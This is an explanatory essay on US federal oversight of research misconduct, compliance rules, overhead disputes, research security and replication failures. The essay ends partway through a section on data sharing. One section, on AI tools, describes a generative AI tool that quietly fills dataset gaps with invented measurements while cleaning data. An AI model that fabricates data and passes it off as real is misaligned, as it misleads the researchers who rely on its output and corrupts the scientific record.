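The current rule, 42 CFR Part 93, appears in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) and applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026. It covers biomedical and behavioral research supported by the NIH and the other Public Health Service agencies.

Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or data so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without proper credit, but it excludes authorship disputes and reuse of one's own text. A scientist can commit misconduct in a grant application alone, even if the application fails. In 2026, the Office of Research Integrity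 (ORI) made a finding of misconduct over research that a former assistant professor had included in two applications.

A finding also has to pass three tests:

- The conduct was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community.
- The scientist acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, which means that it is more likely true than not.

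The 2024 revision defines recklessness for the first time, as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that this could make supervisors more accountable. A professor who ignores repeated warnings about a student's data might now count as reckless, but one who had no warning of a student's deception probably would not.

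The university or HHS has to prove misconduct, but a scientist who claims honest error has to prove the error was honest. If a scientist knowingly destroys the relevant notebooks after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them and refuses to hand them over, that is evidence of misconduct. The rule normally covers only misconduct from the past six years, but it also covers older misconduct if the scientist keeps using or citing the suspect data for their own benefit.

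The definition is deliberately narrow and leaves out most careless or misleading research. The Public Health Service's 1989 definition also covered "other practices that seriously deviate" from accepted ones. In 1995 a federal commission proposed an even broader definition, which included intentionally impeding other people's research. The government-wide definition of 2000 rejected both. A narrow definition tells scientists more clearly what they may not do, which matters when a finding of misconduct can end a career. But a funder can't use misconduct rules against a scientist who runs twenty analyses and reports only the one that worked, unless the omission misrepresents the research badly enough to count as falsification.

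### From allegation to appeal

To receive Public Health Service research money, an institution must have an assurance on file with ORI. The assurance, which the institution renews every year, commits it to maintain and follow procedures for handling allegations. ORI's *Annual Report 2025* reports more than 6,000 assurance records. About 62% belong to small institutions, which may file a short statement instead of full procedures if they agree to report every allegation to ORI.

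Suppose a postdoctoral researcher notices that two figures in an NIH-funded paper show the same image with different labels, and tells the university. The case could then pass through five stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | University official | Is the allegation credible, specific and covered by the rule? | None fixed |
| Inquiry | University official or committee | Does the evidence justify an investigation? | 90 days |
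| Investigation | University committee, then a senior official | Did misconduct occur, and who committed it? | 180 days |
| Federal review | ORI | Was the process sound, and should there be a federal finding? | None fixed |
| Appeal | Administrative law judge, then the Assistant Secretary for Health | Are ORI's finding and the proposed sanctions reasonable? | 60 days for the judge |

The university should secure the laboratory's files before or when it tells the accused scientist about the allegation, so that nobody can alter them. During the investigation it has to interview the postdoc, the scientist and other witnesses, and record and transcribe the interviews. The scientist cannot attend the witnesses' interviews but receives the transcripts, and has 30 days to comment on the draft report. If the university needs more than 180 days, it has to ask ORI for an extension.

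ORI works mainly from the university's file. It can ask for more evidence, run its own analysis of the images and meet the scientist. It may then close the case, settle it or make a finding of misconduct. HHS can require corrections to papers, impose supervision, ban the scientist from advisory committees, end a grant or try to recover the money. A separate official decides on debarment, which excludes someone from funding across the federal government. The six findings in 2024 led to two debarments and five supervision plans (Martin and Merrill, 2026, *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report*).

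When a scientist appeals, the judge now reviews only the existing record and considers only whether ORI's finding is reasonable and free of material error. The kind of hearing that cleared Imanishi-Kari is no longer available. HHS had proposed a limited hearing for cases with a genuine dispute over facts, but dropped the idea after a commenter argued that the process already had enough safeguards. The change makes appeals quicker, but a finding can be reasonable and still wrong, so the accused now depends heavily on the quality of the university's investigation.

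### Universities as judges of their own staff

The university has practical advantages over an outside federal investigator in examining misconduct. It already has the notebooks and computers, it knows who worked in the laboratory, and as the employer it can tell people to cooperate.

A university that finds its own scientist guilty of misconduct may lose the grants and prestige that a successful laboratory brings in. The federal rule requires universities to deal with conflicts of interest among the people who handle a case, such as a committee member who has published with the accused, but it does much less about the interest of the university as a whole. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) offers help to institutions that are too small to investigate without a conflict, but a large university also has a conflict when it has $50 million at stake.

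The university also has the most freedom at the start, when outsiders know least. It has to send ORI an inquiry report if it decides to investigate, but if it drops the matter earlier, it generally only has to keep records that ORI could request later. This is a form of fire-alarm oversight in which the university itself handles the allegations.

If a university handles cases badly, ORI can issue a reprimand, place the university under special review or have HHS take over the proceedings. For serious or repeated failures, it can revoke the university's assurance, which would cut off all Public Health Service research money. This threat may not be very credible, because revocation would also stop the work of thousands of scientists who had done nothing wrong. ORI handled 18 compliance reviews in 2025.

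The NSF relies less on universities. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, often refers allegations to the university but can investigate them directly. A senior NSF official then decides the outcome. The agency can therefore bypass a university that has a conflict of interest, and the office that investigates a case does not decide it.

The two agencies have also found different kinds of misconduct. As of about 2013, roughly 90% of the NSF's findings concerned plagiarism, while more than 90% of ORI's concerned fabrication or falsification. Physicists and engineers may plagiarize more than biologists do, or people may rarely report faked data to the NSF. Anyone can check for plagiarism by comparing two texts, but usually only someone close to the laboratory would know that an experiment never happened.

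### What the numbers show

ORI's 2025 report and ORI's *Annual Report CY 2024* give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Total closures | 119 | 177 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| University investigated and found no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| University found misconduct, ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
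| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) puts the usual number of findings at about ten a year and calls the 2025 total the lowest since at least 2006. In the 1990s, ORI still investigated cases itself, and from 1993 to 1997 it made 76 findings of misconduct and 74 of no misconduct.

However, the bottom row greatly understates how often someone established misconduct. Universities had found it in about two-thirds (84 of 127) of the cases that ORI closed in 2025 after a full investigation. This is some evidence that universities don't always protect their own, but it is limited, because a university that wanted to protect someone would try to stop the case before a full investigation.

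ORI declined to add its own finding in 82 of those 84 cases. It may decline because it considers the university's sanctions sufficient or, according to an archived ORI page, because the university used a different definition of misconduct or standard of proof. The university's decision still stands, but the scientist avoids a published federal finding. HHS proposed letting ORI publish notices of university investigations in such cases, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected, citing confidentiality and federal overreach. A university that later hires the scientist may therefore never learn about the case.

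The fall in allegations from 713 to 446 doesn't show that misconduct declined, since people may have become less willing to report it or less confident that ORI would act. The backlog is also hard to interpret, because ORI reports 231 cases carried into 2025, whereas the 2024 figures imply only 36 (38 carried over, plus 117 opened, minus 119 closed). ORI probably changed what it counts.

ORI is small for this workload. An archived staff page from March 2025 listed two dozen people, according to The Scientist. That year's federal job cuts then disrupted the office, which later took the page down. ORI has had five directors in 20 years, often with long gaps between them. But staffing can't fully explain why ORI made fewer misconduct findings in 2025, because it closed about 50% more cases that year than in 2024.

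Surveys suggest that even the universities' findings cover only part of the problem, though it is hard to know how much. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. A Dutch survey published in 2022, which used a method that hides individual answers, estimated that about 8% had fabricated or falsified data in the previous three years.

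Suppose that 100,000 scientists work with Public Health Service money. If 2% of them cheat once in a 20-year career, there would be about 100 new cases a year, not far above the 84 that universities established. If 8% cheat in any three-year period, there would be more than 2,600 a year, and universities would be catching about 3%. Survey answers include minor adjustments that no committee would call misconduct, and respondents may falsely admit or deny cheating. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that two findings a year, or even ten, is close to the true number of cases.

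### Paying the whistleblower

Detection depends mostly on people inside the laboratory. Part 93 forbids retaliation against those who report misconduct, but it offers them no reward and does not even require the university to tell them whether it has decided to investigate. A graduate student who reports a supervisor may lose a reference, a project and several years of work.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone knowingly obtains federal money through false claims. The defendant may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower usually receives 15–25% of the money recovered when the government takes over the case, and 25–30% when it does not.

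Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University, brought such a suit. He alleged that a research technician in a lung laboratory had faked data, and that Duke had used the data in applications and reports for grants from the NIH and the EPA. Duke discovered problems with the data after it dismissed the technician for stealing money. In March 2019 Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle the allegations, which covered 30 grants. Thomas received $33.75 million of the settlement, or 30%.

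Suppose a laboratory used fake data to win a $3 million grant, and an employee who knows this expects to lose $500,000 in future earnings by reporting it. Under Part 93, the employee can only lose money. Under the False Claims Act, the university might owe $9 million, and the employee might receive a quarter of it, or $2.25 million. Ignoring legal costs, the employee can expect to gain by suing if the chance of success is more than 22%.

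The threat of losing $9 million in a suit can also give the university a financial reason to admit the fraud. If it admits the fraud, it may have to repay the $3 million, which is cheaper on average than a cover-up whenever the chance of a successful suit is above one in three. If a cover-up risked only repayment, the university would have no such reason. The threat of a suit is also more credible than the threat of revoking an assurance, because the penalty can be scaled to the size of the fraud and a private citizen can start the suit.

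But the reward depends on the amount of money involved, not on the damage to science. A fabricated result in a cheap but influential study might do great harm and attract no lawsuit. A whistleblower may also gain by waiting while the laboratory wins more grants, although the law discourages this by generally letting only the first person to file bring the case. A university that fears a lawsuit may treat every internal complaint as a legal threat, making honest mistakes harder to discuss. We can't tell from one large settlement how these effects balance out, but it gave university lawyers a reason to take complaints seriously.

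### When an AI tool invents the data

A finding of misconduct under Part 93 depends on the state of mind of the person who did something wrong. Generative AI complicates this because it can produce made-up data without anyone intending it.

In May 2026 the NIH and ORI reminded researchers that they may commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI in ways that depart from accepted practice. Examples include generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, altering images without full disclosure, and copying substantial text through an AI tool. In August ORI issued guidance for the institutions that judge such cases. The guidance did not create a new offense or change the standard of proof.

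Researchers are responsible for what their AI tools produce. Suppose a scientist asks an AI tool to clean a dataset, the tool fills the gaps with invented measurements, and the scientist publishes them as real. The scientist acted intentionally if the aim was to publish invented data, and knowingly if the scientist noticed the invented numbers and used them anyway. If the scientist knew that such tools invent data and didn't care enough to check, that is probably reckless. Otherwise it may be an honest error, but the scientist has to prove it, according to the summary of the guidance in the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*. The NSF's own definition covers misconduct committed through other people or AI tools.

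Disclosing AI use helps a scientist's defense, but someone who discloses a use that the field considers unacceptable can still be guilty of misconduct. The University of Arizona therefore tells researchers to keep all their chat logs. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, points out that these logs may be hard to recover later because they can be on personal devices or on several companies' servers.

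It is less clear whether invented references count as misconduct. In May the NIH and ORI warned that presenting nonexistent references as real could be fabrication of data. Under the narrower August guidance, an invented reference may fall outside the rule unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review, because fabrication concerns data or results and a reference is usually neither. This reading is closer to the wording of the regulation, but it means a scientist could submit a paper full of invented sources without committing federal misconduct. Journals and funders can still punish this under their own policies.

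ORI also says that institutions should not base a finding of misconduct on an AI detector alone. Using AI is not in itself misconduct, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not prove that anyone had faked an experiment. Detectors also make mistakes, which matter a great deal when most scientists are honest.

Suppose that 10 papers in 1,000 contain fabricated images, and that a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest papers. It would flag 8 fabricated papers and about 20 honest ones, so a flagged paper would have a 29% chance of being fabricated, well short of "more likely than not". Suppose investigators then find no record that the laboratory behind a flagged paper bought the necessary reagents, and that such a gap is ten times as likely if the experiment never took place as if it did. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance of fabrication rises to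 about 80%. The detector can therefore help investigators choose which papers to examine, but they need further evidence, such as purchase records, to show that a paper is probably fabricated.

Spector-Bagdady argues in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* that intent is hard to establish after a tool has fabricated something, and that institutions should set standards in advance. This seems right, and the definition of misconduct makes such standards more urgent. Unchecked use gets easier to call reckless as the risk that AI tools invent data becomes common knowledge. But misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and if most laboratories stop checking what their tools produce, a scientist who doesn't check will no longer be departing from it. HHS counts its funding agencies' policies as part of accepted practice, so the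 NIH could prevent this by stating what researchers must verify before they publish.

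## What do audits and compliance rules achieve, and what do they cost?

Misconduct proceedings involve few scientists each year, but everyone with a federal grant has to follow rules on money, safety and disclosure. These rules save some public money and probably prevent some serious harm. They also take up a good deal of researchers' time, and most do not test whether the science is right.

### What the government checks

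Suppose a university wins an NIH grant to test a cancer drug in mice and then in a few patients. The project has to meet requirements in at least seven areas:

| Area | Requirement | Who mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Costs must be reasonable, necessary for the project and charged consistently | University, then auditors |
| Effort reporting | Salaries charged to the grant must match the work people did on it | University, then auditors |
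| Human participants | A board must approve the study and how it obtains consent | Review board, often at the university |
| Animals | A committee must approve the experiments and inspect the facilities | University committee |
| Conflicts of interest | Researchers must disclose relevant financial interests | University |
| Data sharing | Researchers must plan how to preserve and share their data | NIH staff |
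| Research security | Researchers must disclose foreign posts and funding | University and NIH |

An institution that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year must hire an independent auditor for a "single audit", which covers all its federal awards. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and reports weaknesses in the institution's controls. An agency's inspector general can also examine one university, or one kind of spending, in more depth. When auditors doubt a charge, they "question" it, and the agency then decides whether the university must repay the money.

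If a laboratory buys a microscope camera, an auditor can ask whether the project needed it and whether the grant was still running, but does not ask whether the images support the paper's conclusions. Ethics boards consider the science somewhat more, because they weigh a study's risks against what researchers might learn from it, but they do this before there are any results. Data sharing makes it easier for other scientists to check a finding, though nobody is required to check it. The audit of the Harvard Six Cities data was an exception in that it did check a study's findings.

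It is easier to measure whether researchers follow rules than whether their research succeeds, and Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, lists this among the reasons for growing paperwork. An official who can't judge an experiment can still see that a form is missing. Financial checks sometimes expose bad science by accident, though, as in the Duke case.

### How much time do the rules take?

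The figure that critics of regulation quote most often is that researchers lose 42% of their research time to administration. It comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), in which federal agencies and research institutions work together to reduce paperwork. For Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, the partnership invited 53,428 leaders of federally funded projects to take part. About 31% entered the survey and 26% gave usable answers. They divided the time they spent on federally funded research into five categories:

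| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Active research, including reading and writing papers | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The last four rows add up to 42.3%, but more than a third of that is time spent writing proposals. Administration in the narrower sense takes 19.3%, which includes buying supplies and managing staff, tasks a laboratory would have even without federal rules. Pure compliance therefore probably takes well under a fifth of the time. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that parts of proposals and reports may contribute to the research and fall outside a strict definition of administration.

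Later writers tend to drop this qualification. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites the surveys when it says that researchers spend more than 40% of their research time on "administrative and regulatory matters". *Compliance Disengagement in Research* says the time goes to "administrative tasks", and Masucci, who co-chairs the partnership, uses similar wording. The difference affects what a reform could achieve, because scientists would still have to compete for grants even if the government abolished half its compliance rules.

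The share hardly changed across three surveys, from about 42% in 2005 and 2012 to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, in 2018. Schneider and colleagues had expected it to rise between 2005 and 2012 because regulations had multiplied. Perhaps universities hired staff to absorb the extra work, or perhaps people can't estimate such shares precisely enough for the surveys to detect an increase. Researchers who resent paperwork may also have been more willing to answer. The surveys are better evidence that the burden is large than of its exact size.

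They also don't show what the share should be. Leonard (2020), in *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, showed colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University a figure of 44.6% and asked, "Is it too high or too low?"

The answers about particular rules are more useful to a reformer. Almost 80% of researchers who dealt with animal care rules said these took substantial time from their research, and about 70% said the same of the rules on human participants. The figure was about 67% for managing project finances, nearly half for effort reporting, and under 20% for conflicts of interest.

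Some evidence also suggests that scientists would use the saved time well. In the 1990s, after agencies had given universities more freedom to manage grants, the partnership surveyed more than 2,500 faculty members. They reported putting 90% of the time they saved into scholarly work, and 73% of that scholarly time directly into research.

### What do institutions spend?

The best-known cost estimates come from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research institutions in disputes over federal rules and so has a reason to estimate high. The National Academies cite its estimates that an institution receiving more than $100 million a year in federal research funds would spend an average of about $444,000 in a year on research security disclosures, and a smaller one about $100,000. The estimates for the NIH's data-sharing policy are nearly $1.4 million a year for large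 institutions and just over $1 million for smaller ones.

The data-sharing figures are forecasts from a 2022 survey, conducted before the NIH began requiring a plan from every project in 2023. They also leave out any benefit from other scientists reusing the data. Still, they illustrate how rules with high fixed costs favor the universities that already win the most grants. The projected cost differs little between large and small institutions, so a university with $500 million in federal research funds would spend about 0.3% of that sum on the policy, while one with $20 million would spend about 5%.

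### What do audits recover and prevent?

The government can recover much less than the amount investigators question. In the early 1990s, a Navy official alleged that Stanford University had overcharged the government by as much as $200 million for overhead, including depreciation on a yacht. Stanford settled in 1994 for $1.2 million, and the Navy made no claim of fraud.

Audits also depend on institutions sending in their reports. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the inspector general responsible for the NIH had found 81 overdue audit reports from foreign grantees.

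There is better evidence that accounting rules can save money. In Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further*, the accounting researcher Anthony Le describes a study of standards introduced in 1996 that required universities to separate a project's direct costs from overhead and to classify expenses consistently. The cost of research fell afterwards, with no observable change in the number of publications or patents. Le and coauthors attribute the savings mostly to better selection, because the NIH could more easily identify applicants likely to spend money on things other than research. If they are right, the rules reduced adverse selection more than moral hazard.

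However, some of the savings may have come from shifting administrative work to professors. Schneider and colleagues say that changes in cost accounting standards stopped most researchers from using grant money to pay departmental staff for this work. If a professor then did it unpaid, the grant would look cheaper even though the same work was still being done.

The benefits of protecting people and animals are harder to measure, because when a board stops a dangerous study there is no injury to record. Preventing even one study like Tuskegee would justify a lot of paperwork. In that study, which ended in 1972, government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. That is a reason to have ethics boards, but it isn't evidence that a longer consent form or a second round of approval protects anyone.

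The largest unknown is how much misspending audits deter. An audit that costs $300,000 and recovers $100,000 is still worth doing if it deters more than $200,000 of misspending at other universities, but nobody can observe that amount directly. An agency could learn more by choosing universities at random for closer audits and comparing their later spending with that of the rest.

### Why do rules accumulate?

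An agency gets most of the benefit of a new rule and bears little of the cost. Suppose the NIH adds a form that takes each of its roughly 40,000 lead investigators two hours a year. The form uses 80,000 hours of their time, worth $6 million at $75 an hour, but the NIH pays only for the staff who read the forms. If a scandal breaks and the NIH had no such form, its leaders take the blame. Two hours also seems trivial to whoever proposes the rule, but twenty such rules would take each investigator a 40-hour week every year.

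Agencies pay part of universities' compliance costs through overhead, but since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part of overhead at 26% of a university's eligible direct costs. A university already at the cap gets no extra money when a new rule raises its administrative costs.

Universities also have an incentive to apply rules more strictly than required, because they risk penalties if a researcher breaks a rule, while the researcher supplies most of the time needed to follow it. According to the National Academies, institutions often choose the strictest interpretation even when a more lenient one would comply. They also found that 62% of the regulations and policies adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. This count gives a minor revision the same weight as a major new program, so it measures burden only roughly.

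A central office could weigh the total cost, but attempts to create one have failed. In 2016 Congress told the White House budget office to set up a Research Policy Board, with members from agencies and universities, to coordinate the rules. The budget office never did, and the authority for the board expired in 2021. The Departments of Energy and Defense avoided the budget office's normal review by issuing some research security criteria as internal policies.

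### Attempts to simplify

The 2025 National Academies report offers 53 options for reform without ranking them. It recommends that agencies harmonize their requirements, match the strictness of rules to the risk, and automate more of the paperwork. For example, a scientist could use one standard biography for every agency, and agencies could tolerate small errors in small transactions. Matching rules to risk seems the most valuable of these ideas, because it would remove work instead of making it more uniform. It is probably also the hardest to adopt, because officials have to accept in advance that some low-risk cases will go wrong.

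Alan Leshner, who chaired the committee, and Alex Helman admit in *Simplify Research Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology) that agencies have implemented few earlier recommendations. They mention simpler peer review at the NIH as an improvement. Agencies had also adopted a 2016 proposal to let a single ethics board review a study run at several institutions. A reply in the same publication, *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, points out that 22 of the 53 options address fragmentation between agencies and that reform requires expert staff, but the government has been cutting its staff.

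The broadest official attempt at change is the budget office's May 2026 proposal to rewrite the general grant regulations. One of its three stated aims is to reduce the burden on recipients, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). But it would also add paperwork. NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* notes that a grant could pay publication costs only if the award required them and the agency approved them beforehand. The university associations COGR, AAU and APLU warn in *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026) that the rule would harm research and education. It was still a proposal on December 7, 2026, according to McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026). So by late 2026 the government had adopted little of what the National Academies suggested.

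### The dispute over indirect costs

Indirect costs are expenses, such as buildings, libraries and compliance offices, that a university cannot assign to a single project. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, and the rate usually applies for several years. At a rate of 55%, a grant with $200,000 of eligible direct costs brings the university another $110,000. In February 2025 the NIH announced a uniform rate of 15%, which would have cut this to $30,000.

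The NIH argued that overhead takes money from research and that private foundations often pay much less of it. At an overhead rate of 55%, $1 million buys about $645,000 of direct research, and at 15% it buys about $870,000. Past audits had also found inflated overhead and personal perks. A university that gets its costs back has less reason to keep them down.

Universities replied that the costs exist no matter who pays them. The extra $225,000 of research in this example still needs laboratories and electricity. Foundations also let grantees charge directly for some expenses that the government counts as overhead. Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that institutions had relied for decades on rates negotiated for their circumstances.

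The universities' argument against a single rate is stronger than the NIH's argument for it, because research costs vary so much. A mathematician needs an office, while a cancer biologist may need an animal facility with its own ventilation and veterinary staff. A 15% rate could more than cover the mathematician's overhead but fall far short of the biologist's. It would also cut the money for compliance offices without removing any of the rules they enforce. The NIH was right that negotiated rates give universities little reason to economize, but accounting standards like those Le studied can address this with less damage.

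A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the policy in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on January 5, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The appeals court found that the policy violated both a provision of spending law and the NIH's own regulations. The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and it dropped its appeals in similar cases involving three other agencies, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). The president's 2027 budget request still included a 15% cap.

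In August 2026 the Department of Education proposed a rule that would let it favor applicants who charge less than their negotiated overhead rate (Borghi, 2026, *August 21, 2026*). Universities would then compete on overhead, and the winners might be the most efficient institutions or simply those rich enough to cover the difference.

### Research security

Research security rules aim to stop foreign governments from taking research or secretly paying the scientists who do it. They rely mainly on disclosure. A scientist who also runs a laboratory in China, for example, has to tell the NIH, which can then judge whether the two jobs conflict.

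*Research Security*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the NIH had implemented 14 of the 15 federal requirements reviewed. But unless it received an allegation, the NIH generally did not check disclosures against sources beyond those required before an award. An agency can therefore meet nearly every requirement and still miss the people most likely to cause trouble, because they are also the least likely to disclose it.

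From 2017 through 2025 the NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference. It found disclosure violations in 264 cases, and the NIH or the institution took action in 223 of those. NIH testimony published by HHS (2024) reports three criminal convictions and two civil settlements, with fewer than 1% of about 40,000 lead investigators linked to such concerns.

Allegations peaked in 2018 and 2019 and fell sharply from 2020, according to 2024 testimony by the NIH's Patricia Valdez. She suggested that outreach to universities may have helped. Universities now report a larger share of the cases themselves, which is some evidence that they take the rules more seriously. But in NIH (2026) figures, agency staff were the most common source of cases, so the number also depends on how hard they look. The pandemic also cut foreign travel in the same period, and some scientists may have learned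 to hide their ties better. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists assessing whether the policies work among the steps Congress could still take.

The reviews also affect some scientists more than others. China was involved in 570 of the 657 allegations the NIH had received by November 2024. GAO notes that some Chinese programs may target ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, which exposes these researchers to more allegations. In an early 2026 report, GAO recommended that five major funding agencies assess whether their safeguards against discrimination in these reviews work.

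Borghi reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 academic institutions to review their academic, financial and research ties to foreign entities of concern. The department called these reviews audits, but the institutions have to examine themselves, so they have the same conflict of interest as in misconduct cases.

The NIH could learn more by checking a random sample of disclosures against publications and foreign university websites. If it checked 2,000 of its 40,000 lead investigators, and 1% had omitted something the search would reveal, it would find about 20 cases. Random selection would not single out scientists by ethnicity, and repeating the check each year would show whether these omissions were becoming rarer.

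## What did funders change after published results failed to replicate?

Audits and compliance rules rarely test whether a result is true. Funders left that to peer reviewers and other scientists in the field. In the 2010s, groups of researchers began to replicate published results in bulk, repeating each study with new data. Roughly half of the results failed to replicate, and in some fields more. The papers had all passed peer review, and many reported publicly funded work, but neither reviewers nor funders had noticed how unreliable they were.

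### How often do results replicate?

Zimmer (2026) recalls two early projects led by the psychologist Brian Nosek. One repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time. The other repeated 50 cancer research experiments on animals and human cells and reproduced fewer than half of the results. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a coalition of more than 50 laboratories, reported on experiments using three common methods, drawn from the country's biomedical papers.

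The US defense research agency DARPA funded the largest project so far, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

| Project | What it repeated | Definition of success | Success rate |
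|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | Statistically significant, same direction | 36% |
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | Replicators' own judgment | 39% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | Effect passed more of five criteria than it failed | 46% |
| Brazil (2025) | 47 experiments | Five separate criteria | 15–45% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | Statistically significant, same pattern | 49% |

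The replication rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and checking whether an effect remains, which is lenient because the pooled data include the original result being tested.

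Effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in SCORE's original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many laboratories test for it, each with 64 people. A result passes the usual 5% threshold only if the correlation in the sample is about 0.25 or more. If journals publish only the results that pass, every published estimate will be at least two and a half times the true correlation. A funder who reads the papers won't see the unpublished studies that missed the threshold.

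These projects did not sample government grants, so nobody knows the failure rate for research funded by agencies such as the NIH. SCORE also replicated only positive results, some of which were bound to look weaker when repeated. But its replications were large enough that a typical one had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples can't explain most of the failures.

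### Could anyone have known?

DARPA wanted a cheaper way to judge research than repeating it, so its SCORE program asked people and machines to predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that human forecasts were right 76% of the time when collected through structured group discussion and 78% when collected through prediction markets, by each method's best measure. Predicting that every paper would fail to replicate would have been right only about half the time.

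Researchers can often recognize a weak result when someone asks them directly. But journal reviewers decide whether a paper deserves publication, and funders seldom ask anyone to estimate the probability that a result will replicate.

A funder could use such forecasts to decide which papers to check. Suppose that half of 1,000 papers would fail to replicate, that forecasts are right 77% of the time both for papers that would replicate and for those that wouldn't, and that the funder can afford 100 replications. Checking only papers forecast to fail would expose about 77 failures, compared with about 50 if the funder chose papers at random. But 23% of the papers forecast to replicate would also fail, and the funder would miss all of these failures unless it checked some papers from that group too.

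None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. The program began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current AI models. SCORE also found that different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related, so a funder probably can't use one cheap check in place of the others.

### Rigor rules

The NIH began to change its application and review process in fiscal 2016. According to NIH (2026), applicants must address the strengths and weaknesses of earlier studies, the design of their own experiments, biological variables such as sex and age, and the identity of key materials such as cell lines. Reviewers assess the answers.

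Under the rules, reviewers see design choices that scientists might otherwise never mention. For example, a reviewer can ask whether whoever measures the tumors will know which mice received the drug. But an application describes only what a scientist plans to do. After the award, the NIH suggests that scientists could use their annual reports to describe the steps they took to avoid bias, so it still relies on their account of what happened in the laboratory.

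There is little evidence that the rules made results more reliable. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists revised forms, new instructions and a training requirement as the outcomes of the agency's earlier work on policy and review. The nearest evidence comes from journals. Nature's life science journals introduced a reporting checklist in 2013, and a 2019 study by the NPQIP Collaborative Group found that the share of their papers reporting randomization, blinding, sample size calculations and exclusions rose from zero to about 16%, while comparison journals hardly changed. The checklist probably improved reporting, but most papers still fell short, and better reporting doesn't guarantee better experiments.

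### Trial registration

A clinical trial often measures many outcomes. If a trial tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A scientist who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success quite often. Registration requires the scientist to name the main outcome in a public database in advance, so others can see whether it was changed. Registration also reveals trials that finished but were never published.

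A 2007 law required registration and public results for many American drug and device trials, and since 2017 the NIH has required both for all the trials it funds. The best-known evidence of an effect is Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's 2015 study of 55 large trials funded by the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

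Factors other than registration may have contributed to the drop. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos accounted for the change. Their comparison shows that outcome switching could have been common in the earlier trials, but without a control group it can't show how much of the drop switching explains.

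Registration also depends on enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of trials covered by the law had reported results within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported them at all. Registering an outcome deters researchers from switching to another only if an editor, reviewer or rival compares the registered outcome with the published paper.

### Sharing data

Data sharing lets other researchers see how the measurements became the published numbers, including any coding errors and convenient exclusions. They can also attempt reproduction, which means rerunning the original analysis on the original data.

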